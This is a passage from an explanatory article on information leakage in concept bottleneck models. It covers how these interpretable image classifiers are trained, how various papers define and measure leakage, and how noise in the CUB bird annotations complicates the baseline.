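# Measuring information leakage in concept bottleneck models, and what occluding annotated object parts can detect

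## How concept bottleneck models work

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that classifies an input in two steps. It first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and then predicts the label, such as the species of a bird, from those concepts. People can therefore see which concepts led to a label, and they can change a concept to see whether the label changes. Leakage is task information that reaches the label but is not part of what the concepts mean. It undermines both uses. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure leakage but have not agreed on one.

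Research groups used the two-step design to recognise faces and animals in 2009, before it had its current name, but end-to-end neural networks, which go straight from pixels to label, soon overtook those systems in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty for every unit that departs from the annotated concept. They tested this method on knee x-rays, where the model predicts a grade of arthritis from ten clinical signs such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds.

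### From pixels to species

A CBM has two parts. The concept predictor g maps the input x to concept scores ĉ = g(x), one number per concept. The label predictor f maps those scores to a label, so the whole model computes ŷ = f(g(x)). The design is appealing because the scores are the only connection between the image and the label, which is meant to ensure that the label depends on the input only through the concepts.

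In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, software crops each photograph and resizes it to 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 numbers for a colour image. A large image network, Inception-v3, turns these into 112 concept scores. The label predictor, a single linear layer, then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each of the 200 species and picks the species with the highest sum. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a photograph of a raven scores 0.97 for "black wing", 0.85 for "medium size" and 0.1 for "large size". If "black wing" has weight 2 for both ravens and crows, "large size" has weight 3 for ravens and "medium size" has weight 3 for crows, then these three concepts contribute 2.24 to raven and 4.49 to crow. The model predicts "crow", and the concept scores show that it does so because it scored the bird as medium-sized instead of large.

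The architecture guarantees that the first part passes only 112 numbers to the second. Whether the number labelled "large size" tracks the bird's size depends on training, not on the architecture.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, developers fit the concept predictor to the annotated concepts and, separately, fit the label predictor to the true concept values. Sequential training starts with the same concept predictor but fits the label predictor to its outputs, errors included. In joint training both parts learn at once, by minimising

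label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where the loss is a measure of error and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network with a narrow layer in the middle. A very large λ approximates sequential training. For the birds, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, so an error on any one concept cost a hundredth of what an error on the species cost.

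| Training scheme | Label predictor learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept values | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | predicted concept scores | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | predicted scores, which it also helps to shape | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End-to-end network | no concepts | 17.5% | – |

Joint training recovers more than half of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, and its concept error is no higher. On the x-rays, however, the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the end-to-end network.

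In independent training, the label predictor learns from true concept values but then has to work with noisy predicted ones, a mismatch that sequential training avoids. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training still keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, because the label predictor learns only from ground-truth concepts. In joint training, the label loss directly affects the concept scores, so they can shift in whatever direction helps the species prediction.

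### Soft and hard scores

A concept score can be soft (a graded number such as 0.97) or hard (rounded to 0 or 1). Many models use probabilities as soft scores. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues use logits, the unbounded raw values that the sigmoid function turns into probabilities. When they gave the joint model's label predictor probabilities instead of logits, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

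Researchers produce hard scores in different ways. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply a threshold to the probabilities. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the label predictor on true binary concepts. For a new image, they average its predictions over the possible combinations of zeros and ones, weighting each by its probability. The terms "hard" and "soft" also vary in meaning. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "hard CBM" only for independently trained models with binary concepts and "soft CBM" only for jointly trained models with probabilities, so when they compare hard and soft CBMs, they also compare training schemes.

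Rounding concept scores discards information, some of it legitimate. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one of the two classes consisted of points whose concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept was a good clue to the label. Label accuracy was 0.997 with soft scores and 0.519, about the level of guessing, with hard ones. But the decimals in a soft score can also encode information unrelated to the concept, and a person looking at 0.97 cannot tell whether they reflect uncertainty or this unrelated information.

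### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with a value that a person supplies. In the raven example, the user sees that the bird is large and sets "large size" to 1 and "medium size" to 0. The model then recomputes the sums as 4.94 for raven and 1.94 for crow. Such corrections are useful when a concept is easier to judge than the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives the example of black wings, which a person can recognise without knowing the species. An intervention changes a value inside the model and does not show what would happen to a real bird if it grew.

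Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by looking up the true values. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In the bird model, several concepts describe one property (red wing, brown wing, black wing), so they corrected each group together, and only where the relevant part of the bird was visible in the photograph. The label predictor of the sequential and joint models takes logits, which have no natural "true" value, so they substituted the 5th percentile of the training logits for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one. Accuracy on the birds improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

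Independently trained models improved most from correction, as expected, because their label predictors had learned from true concept values. One x-ray model trained jointly with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when true values replaced its predicted ones. Its scores had drifted from the concepts they were named after, and its label predictor depended on the drifted scores.

There is less evidence on real users. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) reports two studies with a total of 705 participants. In the first, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time unaided, 81% when they saw the model's label, and 83% when they also saw the concepts, whether or not they could edit them. The differences among the three aided groups were not statistically significant. Concepts helped on the emails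 that the model got wrong, where people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The second study used two species of sparrow. Across both studies, the benefits appeared when people found the task hard, could easily identify the concepts and actively used the controls.

### Concept embedding models

A short list of concepts rarely holds everything that is useful for the label, and a strict bottleneck then costs accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened the bottleneck. Their concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept from the image, one for the case that the concept is present (c⁺) and one for the case that it is absent (c⁻), along with a probability p that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

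p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

for every concept, and the user sees p.

For the raven, p is 0.1 for "large size", so the mixture is one tenth of the "large" vector and nine tenths of the "not large" vector. If a user sets p to 1, the mixture becomes the "large" vector alone. To make the model respond to such changes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace p with its true value during training, with a probability of 0.25 for each concept.

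In one of their bird experiments, the model had 28 concepts and vectors of length 16, so the label predictor received 448 numbers while a user would see 28. Both vectors depend on the image, and nothing in the training restricts them to information about their concept. CEMs are more accurate as a result. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), a CEM reached 76.9% species accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a jointly trained CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented the design as a way past the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Parisini and colleagues argue that the trade-off remains and that CEMs favour accuracy, because they base their label predictions on the vectors rather than the probabilities. Consistent with this view, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CEMs lost little accuracy when a user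 set a few concepts wrongly. They suggested that the vector for the wrong state still carries information about the label.

### The birds dataset

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from one photo dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 Flickr images of 200 bird species, with about 60 images for most species. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled every image with 312 binary attributes in 28 groups; belly colour alone has 15 options. They also marked the pixel position of 15 body parts, such as the beak and tail, and whether each part was visible. The published position is the median over five workers. These keypoints locate a part but don't trace its outline, so anyone who wants to hide the part has to decide how large a patch to cover. Caltech warns that some CUB images also appear in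 ImageNet, which developers commonly use to pretrain image networks, including the Inception-v3 network in the bird model above. Some of the test images may therefore have been in a network's pretraining data.

CUB has two kinds of concept label. The original, image-level labels record what one crowdworker saw in one photograph, with a certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). Koh and colleagues considered these too noisy, since the workers were not birders and one might call a belly red where another called it rufous. They took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are annotated "black wing", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 of the 312. Most later work uses these class-level labels.

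Under class-level labels, two photographs of the same species have identical concept values, even if one shows the whole bird and the other only its head. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that this approximation has exceptions, because parts can be hidden and birds of the same species can differ by sex and age. In the knee x-rays, by contrast, two knees with the same grade can differ in their concepts, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out. What counts as normal accuracy depends a good deal on how far the CUB labels can be trusted, and the two kinds of label often disagree.

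### Information in bits

Several leakage scores use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty about something before one has looked. For a label Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and with base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears on learning something else, here a concept C:

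I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty left once C is known.

Suppose there are four equally common species and two of them have black wings. Each species has probability ¼, so the entropy H(Y) is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. Knowing whether the wings are black leaves two equally likely species, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the concept carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the species. For 200 equally common species, the entropy is log₂ 200, about 7.6 bits.

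If the photograph fully determines the species in the four-species example, it contains one more bit of information about the species than the wing concept does, and a model that relied only on the wing concept could be right only half the time. Havasi and colleagues call a set of concepts sufficient when this extra information, I(Y; X | C), is zero, meaning that the image X adds nothing about the label Y once the concepts C are known.

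With real data the probabilities are unknown, so researchers have to estimate the information. Havasi and colleagues train a predictor and add its average log-probability for the correct label to H(Y). In the example, a good predictor gives the correct species a probability of ½, whose logarithm is −1, so the estimate is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the correct value. A poorly trained predictor would lower the estimate, so the result depends on the predictor as well as on the concepts.

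### What rests on the promise

A person who reads "curved beak: 0.95" assumes the score describes the beak. That reading is wrong if the label came partly from somewhere else, whether from vectors the user never sees, the decimals of the scores, or image features that merely accompany a curved beak. Correcting the scores then fails too, as Saralajew and colleagues explain, because the label predictor is fitted to the scores as the model produces them. If the "curved beak" score follows signs of the species elsewhere in the picture, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence of species, and a person who corrects the score by looking at the beak is supplying a number with a different meaning.

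Parisini and colleagues give a hypothetical clinical example of leakage. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describe. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A clinician who then corrects the grade also overwrites this information, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

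## What counts as leakage

Researchers use the word "leakage" for three faults. A model can send information to the label predictor by a route outside the concept scores (a bypass). The scores can contain information beyond the concept, for example in their decimals (surplus information). Or the model can compute a score from image features that accompany the concept, such as using the bill to score a concept about the wing (proxy evidence). Each fault can occur without the other two, so a test for one can miss the others.

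### Four species and one concept

Consider four equally common species: bluebird, cardinal, crow and raven. The only concept is "black wings", which is true of crows and ravens. As in the earlier calculation, the species has an entropy of 2 bits and the concept supplies 1 of them. Suppose that a model gives every photograph of a species the same score (the figures are invented):

| Species | True concept value | Concept score | Rounded score |
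|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cardinal | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Crow | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Raven | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The rounded scores are all correct, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the four unrounded scores all differ, so the score identifies the species:

I(Y; Ĉ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Ĉ) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

The true concept holds only 1 bit. The other bit is surplus information, which separates crows from ravens and bluebirds from cardinals.

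A simple linear label predictor can use this bit by computing 2as − a² for each species, where s is the photograph's score and a is the species' usual score. The result is highest for the species whose usual score is closest to s. For a photograph of a crow, s is 0.8, so crow gets 0.64 and raven 0.63, and the label is correct. If a user sees that the wings are black and corrects the score to its true value, 1, crow gets 0.96 and raven gets 0.99, so the correction makes the predictor wrongly label the bird a raven.

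A model can also be faulty when its scores are exact, 0 for bluebirds and cardinals and 1 for crows and ravens. If it passes the label predictor a hidden vector that identifies the species, it gets every label right through a bypass. If it has no such vector but outputs 1 whenever it detects the heavy black bill that crows and ravens share, it relies on proxy evidence. Its scores then contain exactly 1 bit and its labels are right half the time, the same as if it had used the wings. The difference would show only on an unusual photograph, such as one of a raven with white wings.

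Conversely, a model might use only the wings but give ravens a higher score because their feathers are glossier. Its scores then contain surplus information even though it uses no proxy evidence.

### Where authors draw the line

Authors broadly agree that surplus information is leakage, but they disagree about bypasses. A bypass violates Koh and colleagues' definition of the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts bypasses as leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does not, on the grounds that a model with a side channel can legitimately be more accurate than its concepts allow. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists a side channel among the remedies for leakage, because the label predictor can then learn from the image directly.

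The definition of leakage affects which models appear to leak least. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two published leakage scores to four architectures. An energy-based model, which rates how well an image, its concepts and a label fit together, scored best by far. Its concept-task leakage was 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary CBM. It scored well because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, and both scores examine only the concept predictions. The comparison used a single training run.

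Whether proxy evidence counts as leakage is even more contentious. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, argue that it is a separate problem. They study locality, the property that a concept score depends only on the part of the image that determines the concept. They use "leakage" to mean that information about the labels or the data distribution gets into the concept predictions, whereas locality concerns whether those predictions stay the same when something irrelevant in the image changes. They also report that models can violate locality on data without shortcuts, where a model gains nothing by using a proxy. However, they blur the distinction between leakage and locality by calling one of their three locality measures "locality leakage".

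Lockhart and colleagues make the same distinction. They list leakage separately from doubts about whether models use the right part of the input, and address only leakage. Saralajew and colleagues also separate the two, using what they call leakage probes to look for bypasses and surplus information, and other tests to look for proxy evidence.

Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored the paper on locality, but his own 2026 paper uses "leakage" more loosely. It introduces leakage as information "not strictly attributable" to a concept's intended meaning, and cites findings about which parts of an image models use as part of the evidence. It also warns against equating leakage with shortcut learning, in which a model relies on cues that happen to work in the training data. Parisini and colleagues note that leakage is sometimes called shortcut learning.

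Much of this confusion disappears if "leakage" refers only to task information that reaches the label predictor and that the true concept values do not contain. Bypasses and surplus information then count as leakage, and proxy evidence counts only when it carries such information, as it often will. For instance, a model that scores "black wings" by the size of the bill would probably give ravens higher scores than crows, although both birds have black wings, because ravens have heavier bills.

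### The demonstrations of 2021

Two papers from 2021 made the problem widely known. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee x-ray models with one concept each. They compared each model with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives only the concept's true value. If the bottleneck works, the model should predict the arthritis grade about as well as the oracle does.

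| Typical error in the grade | Lowest and highest over ten single concepts | All ten concepts together |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models did far better than the oracle. Using only the tenth concept, the oracle had an error of 0.80 and the joint model had an error of 0.44, almost as low as that of a model with all ten concepts. A single number, nominally a clinical sign, contained most of the joint model's information about the grade. The result depends on the weight λ of the concept loss, which was 1 in this experiment.

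The sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and the same error for the tenth. This suggests that their scores also contained some surplus information, although Margeloiu and colleagues described the sequential and independent models as similar to the oracle.

In the same paper, Margeloiu and colleagues looked for proxy evidence in the bird models using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg color", none of three mapping methods highlighted the leg. This was true of both the joint model and the independently trained one, so training the label predictor on true concepts does not make the concept predictor use the right part of the image. The team cautioned that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models. The paper doesn't use the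 word "leakage", but later authors cite it for both findings, which may be one reason people confuse the two.

The second paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), showed that leakage does not require joint training. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using images from the MNIST dataset. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every image and useless for the task. Training was sequential, so the concept predictor learned without the odd and even labels. The label predictor was still right 69% of the time using the concept predictor's probabilities, compared with 50% for guessing.

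They explain this by noting that a classifier's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Two images that are both clearly not fours therefore still get different scores, and these differences reflect the overall shape of the digit. Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with threes and fours as the missing digits, and obtained 67% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones.

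Lockhart and colleagues also built a simpler case that closely resembles the four species. The points form four clusters centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is true of the upper two clusters, and the label is 0, 1, 0 and 1 from bottom to top, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. If the model's raw score equals the height, the sigmoid function turns the four heights into 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Both the concept and the label are easy to read from these numbers. In their experiment, label accuracy was 86% with soft scores and 49.5% with hard ones.

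Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a relevant concept is missing. They generated data with three independent binary concepts and a label that is positive if at least two of them are true. They then jointly trained a model with only two of the concepts. The true values of those two determine the label half the time, so they allow an accuracy of at most 75%, but the model exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or less. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75 (a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Even in a model with all three concepts, each score predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65, although the concepts were independent.

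### Whether hard scores leak

Lockhart and colleagues found that rounding removed the leakage in their experiments, and they conclude that it prevents leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues agree that hard CBMs cannot leak "by definition". Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, based on an experiment with meaningless concepts. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and drew random dividing planes through the space of pixel values. Each plane defined a "concept", true of the images on one side of it. They then tried to predict from these concepts whether each digit was odd or even.

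| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The soft scores were always better, but the hard values also became quite informative. Mahinpei and colleagues see this as a sign that leakage may affect concept models whatever form the scores take. Saralajew and colleagues similarly point out that, for birds with class-level labels, a full list of correct zeros and ones can identify the species, so hard scores do not keep species information out.

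These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. The hard values in the random-concept experiment are the true values, so under a definition that compares scores with true concepts, only the gap between the two columns (14 percentage points for 100 concepts) is leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues use a looser baseline, which is what a person would expect the concepts to reveal.

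Hard scores can still leak on the stricter baseline if they contain errors. Suppose the "black wings" score is 1 for crows and ravens, wrongly 1 for cardinals, and 0 for bluebirds. A score of 0 then identifies the bluebird, which the true concept value could not do because it is also 0 for cardinals. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the formula.

### The formal definitions

Espinosa Zarlenga gives two definitions in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, both of which compare a concept's learned representation Ĉᵢ with its true value Cᵢ. Task leakage occurs when the representation is more informative about the label:

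I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Inter-concept leakage occurs when it is more informative about another concept:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

Parisini and colleagues distinguish the same two types and base numerical measures on them. In the four-species example, the graded score carries 2 bits of information about the species and the true concept carries 1, so there is 1 bit of task leakage. We can test for inter-concept leakage by adding the concept "long tail", which is true of cardinals and ravens. Knowing whether a bird has black wings doesn't help to predict whether its tail is long, so the true concepts share 0 bits. But the graded "black wings" score identifies the species and therefore the tail length, so it shares 1 bit with "long tail".

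Whether the model with a hidden vector leaks depends on what Ĉ stands for. If Ĉ is only the score that the user sees, it contains 1 bit, like the concept, so it shows no leakage. If Ĉ also includes the vector, it contains 2 bits, so it shows leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga includes the vector, treating anything that bypasses the scores as a shared part of every concept's representation.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses a conditional formula instead:

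I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

This is the information that the scores add for someone who already knows the true concepts. For the graded score it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the same as before. The two formulas disagree on the hard score that is wrong about cardinals. That score contains 0.81 bits about the species, less than the concept's 1 bit, so comparing totals shows no task leakage. The conditional formula gives half a bit, because the score differs between cardinals and bluebirds, which together make up half the photographs. Comparing totals can miss leakage when a score loses some information about the concept but gains other information.

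The formulas also give different results when there are several concepts. "Black wings" and "long tail" together identify all four species. If both are in the model, the graded "black wings" score adds no information about the species beyond the full set of true concepts, so the conditional formula gives 0 bits. The one-concept comparison still gives 1 bit. The difference matters to users because correcting the score would still change the label in unexpected ways.

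*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* works with accuracy and defines leakage as

Λ = max(model accuracy − best accuracy possible with true concepts, 0).

With one concept and graded scores, this difference is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. Calculating it doesn't require estimating information in bits, but it captures only leakage that helps the label predictor choose correct labels.

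*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) also defines "task leakage", but as I(Y; X | C) > 0, where X is the image. Havasi and colleagues use the same quantity to judge whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the label. If C means the true concepts, this quantity is 1 bit in the example for every model, even one whose predictions about the wings are perfect, so it measures how much a model could gain by leaking rather than how much it leaks.

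### Why the concept loss creates no bottleneck

The definitions leave open why training produces scores like these. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace them to the training objective. The concept loss rewards each representation Zⱼ for predicting its concept Cⱼ, which pushes it to be sufficient, meaning that it contains everything there is to know about the concept. A bottleneck also needs the representation to be minimal, meaning that it contains nothing else:

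I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0.

A representation has no leakage if, once the concept value is known, it provides no further information about the image. Standard training has no term that penalizes leakage, so a representation could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept objective.

The graded score in the example is sufficient, because it always shows whether the wings are black. It is not minimal, because crows and ravens have different scores despite having the same concept value. The difference amounts to 1 bit.

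When scores are probabilities, the argument needs a small qualification, because the usual concept loss favours exact zeros and ones. This loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and it averages 0.16 for the four graded scores and 0 for exact ones. But with exact scores the label predictor cannot tell two species apart, which gives a label loss of 0.69, while graded scores allow the label loss to approach 0. With λ = 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues chose for birds, graded scores add 0.0016 to the total loss through the concept term and reduce the label loss by up to 0.69. Exact scores give a lower total only when λ exceeds about 4. Even then, scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.998 and 0.999 would cut the concept loss to 0.0015 and still identify every species, so the concept loss makes the surplus smaller without removing it.

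Minimality is stricter than the absence of task leakage. A score of 0.8 for birds facing left and 0.9 for birds facing right would add no information about the species, but it would not be minimal because it encodes the direction. Almudévar and colleagues found that CBMs keep this kind of information too. In one experiment, they used artificial images of coloured shapes, with the shape as the label. The concepts omitted the floor and wall colours, which helped to predict the label, and the orientation, which did not. The researchers measured how much a model's representation reduced uncertainty about each omitted factor beyond what the true concepts already explained. The reduction was 18% for the colours and 21% for the orientation in a CBM, compared with 46% and 43% in an ordinary network without concepts, so concept training had removed some of the information but not all of it. On the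 bird photographs, the reduction was 3.8% for both the CBM and the ordinary network.

The energy-based design had almost no leakage according to *Measuring What Matters*, but here it kept the most information about the colours, at 47%. The datasets differ, and Almudévar and colleagues examined the internal representation instead of the displayed concept predictions.

The table applies each formula to the displayed score in four versions of the example, with "black wings" as the only concept.

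| Quantity | Graded scores | Exact scores and a hidden vector | Exact scores read from the bill | Hard score, wrong for cardinals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | −0.19 bits |
| I(Y; Ĉ \| C) | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| I(Ĉ; X \| C), zero if minimal | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Accuracy above the best possible with true concepts | 50 points | 50 points, but exempt | 0 | 0 |
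| I(Y; X \| C) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

No formula distinguishes the model that uses the bill from one that uses the wings, because the two produce identical scores. A formula can distinguish them if each photograph has its own concept labels. Suppose the wings are hidden in half the photographs of crows and ravens, and annotators mark "black wings" as absent in those photographs. The true labels then contain only 0.31 bits about the species, while the score computed from the bill still contains 1 bit, so the model that uses the bill has 0.69 bits of task leakage.

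## Why the amount of leakage has no agreed zero point

A leakage score is the information in a model's concept scores minus the information in the true concepts. Anyone who has the model can estimate the first amount, but the second depends on who annotated the concepts and how. CUB has two sets of annotations that give very different values for the second amount, so a typical jointly trained CBM leaks heavily when measured against one set and not at all when measured against the other.

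### What accuracy leaves open

Label accuracy and concept accuracy, which developers already report, do not always reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues found this in pairs of models with almost the same label accuracy and almost the same concept accuracy. They replaced every predicted concept with its true value and measured how far label accuracy then fell below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts.

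| Synthetic dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
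| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

Both 3dshapes models made almost no errors, yet one lost 67 points when it received the true concepts. Its concept scores rounded to the true values, so its label predictor must have depended on the decimals. Parisini and colleagues consider such a drop a sure sign of leakage in a CBM, but they warn that a model without one may still leak.

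On CUB, concept accuracy is even less informative. Saralajew and colleagues point out that every photograph of a species has the same class-level labels, so a model can score 100% by recognising the species and outputting its list of concepts, without using the wing or the beak. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, add that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect a model's performance.

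### The quantity that every score subtracts

Scores for surplus information therefore bring in the true concepts, and most of them do so by subtraction.

| Score | Measured on the model | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus accuracy (Λ) | label accuracy | best label accuracy possible with true concepts |
| Concepts-task leakage | information about the label in a concept score | information about the label in the true concept |
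| Interconcept leakage | information that two concept scores share | information that the two true concepts share |
| Oracle impurity score | how well one concept's score predicts another concept | how well one concept's true value predicts another concept |
| LEAK | how well the scores of the least relevant concepts predict the label | how well the true values of those concepts predict it |

The conditional formula I(Y; Ĉ | C) also needs the true concepts, because it measures how much information about the label the scores add to them. Tests for a bypass are an exception, because they compare a model's label accuracy with the accuracy achievable from its own visible scores.

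To compute LEAK, the score that Debole and colleagues propose, one subtracts the true concepts' result from the result for the model's scores, averages these gaps with negative ones counted as zero, and divides by one minus the true concepts' average result. Suppose the model's scores always achieve 0.7. If the true concepts always achieve 0.6, LEAK is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If noisier annotations lower the true concepts' result to 0.4, LEAK doubles to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, although the model has not changed.

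With synthetic data, researchers can choose the subtracted quantity themselves. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, a small neural network generates the label from the true concepts and a "leakage term", which contains information that the concepts leave out. The researchers control how many input features go into the concepts and how much of the remaining information goes into the leakage term, so they decide how much task information lies outside the concepts, an amount nobody has on record for photographs.

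### Two sets of labels for the same birds

Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's image-level and class-level labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. When they kept only the labels that crowdworkers had marked as definite, about 55% of the pairs, agreement rose only to about 84%, so the workers' doubts do not seem to explain most of the conflicts.

They identify three sources of disagreement:

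- **Hidden parts.** A species may have grey legs that are out of view in a given photograph. The class-level label for grey legs is still "present".
- **Majority voting.** If most photographs of a species show males, a feature of the females can lose the vote, and its label becomes "absent" even where a photograph clearly shows it.
- **Worker error.** In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker nevertheless annotated its body and tail.

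In 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker marked a concept as present but the class-level label is "absent". That is about 12% of all pairs, compared with about 6% for the opposite conflict. Hidden parts should mostly produce the opposite conflict, so voting and worker error probably matter more. Yet Saralajew and colleagues also found the lowest agreement for concepts that are hard to see, such as tail attributes, and call visibility a primary driver of the noise. Both findings could be true if workers often guess about parts they cannot see clearly.

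A model that reproduced the image-level labels perfectly would score only 82% against the class-level labels. The jointly trained CBM in the audit scores 94.8%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score so far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species instead of what is visible. This conclusion depends on the image-level labels being correct, and they are not reliable enough to assume that. If some of the conflicts between the two sets of labels are worker errors, a model that correctly identified what is visible in each image could also exceed 82%.

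One result in the audit suggests that such errors are common. A CBM trained on image-level labels matched those labels 80% of the time on test photographs, but it matched the class-level labels, which were not used in training, 84% of the time. Random mistakes by individual workers would have this effect, because a model learns the overall pattern rather than each mistake. The same result would also appear if the model had learned to recognise species.

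### How well the true concepts identify a species

To measure how much the annotated concepts reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the 112 image-level labels, without the photographs. They used logistic regression, a neural network with two hidden layers and a set of decision trees. The neural network was the most accurate, at 37.5%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. When they hid every label that was less than definite, accuracy dropped to about 25%.

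Saralajew and colleagues explicitly do not treat 37.5% as the most that a CBM could achieve without leakage, for two reasons. Workers' labeling errors lose information, so a model that recognized the concepts correctly could identify more species than the labels allow. An image model may also pick up shades and proportions that a yes-or-no label omits.

The classifiers may also limit performance. They were trained on 4,796 photographs, about 24 per species, and the best possible predictor might do better. But the three types of classifier gave similar results, which suggests that the labels are the limiting factor.

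The figure of 37.5% might also be too high, because a worker who guesses the colour of a hidden tail from the kind of bird adds information about the species that the tail in the photograph does not provide.

Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the figure as the centre of a "reference band" with no exact limits. They place two results for their most constrained model, 25% and 43%, within the band, so it is at least 18 percentage points wide.

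### One model with two amounts of leakage

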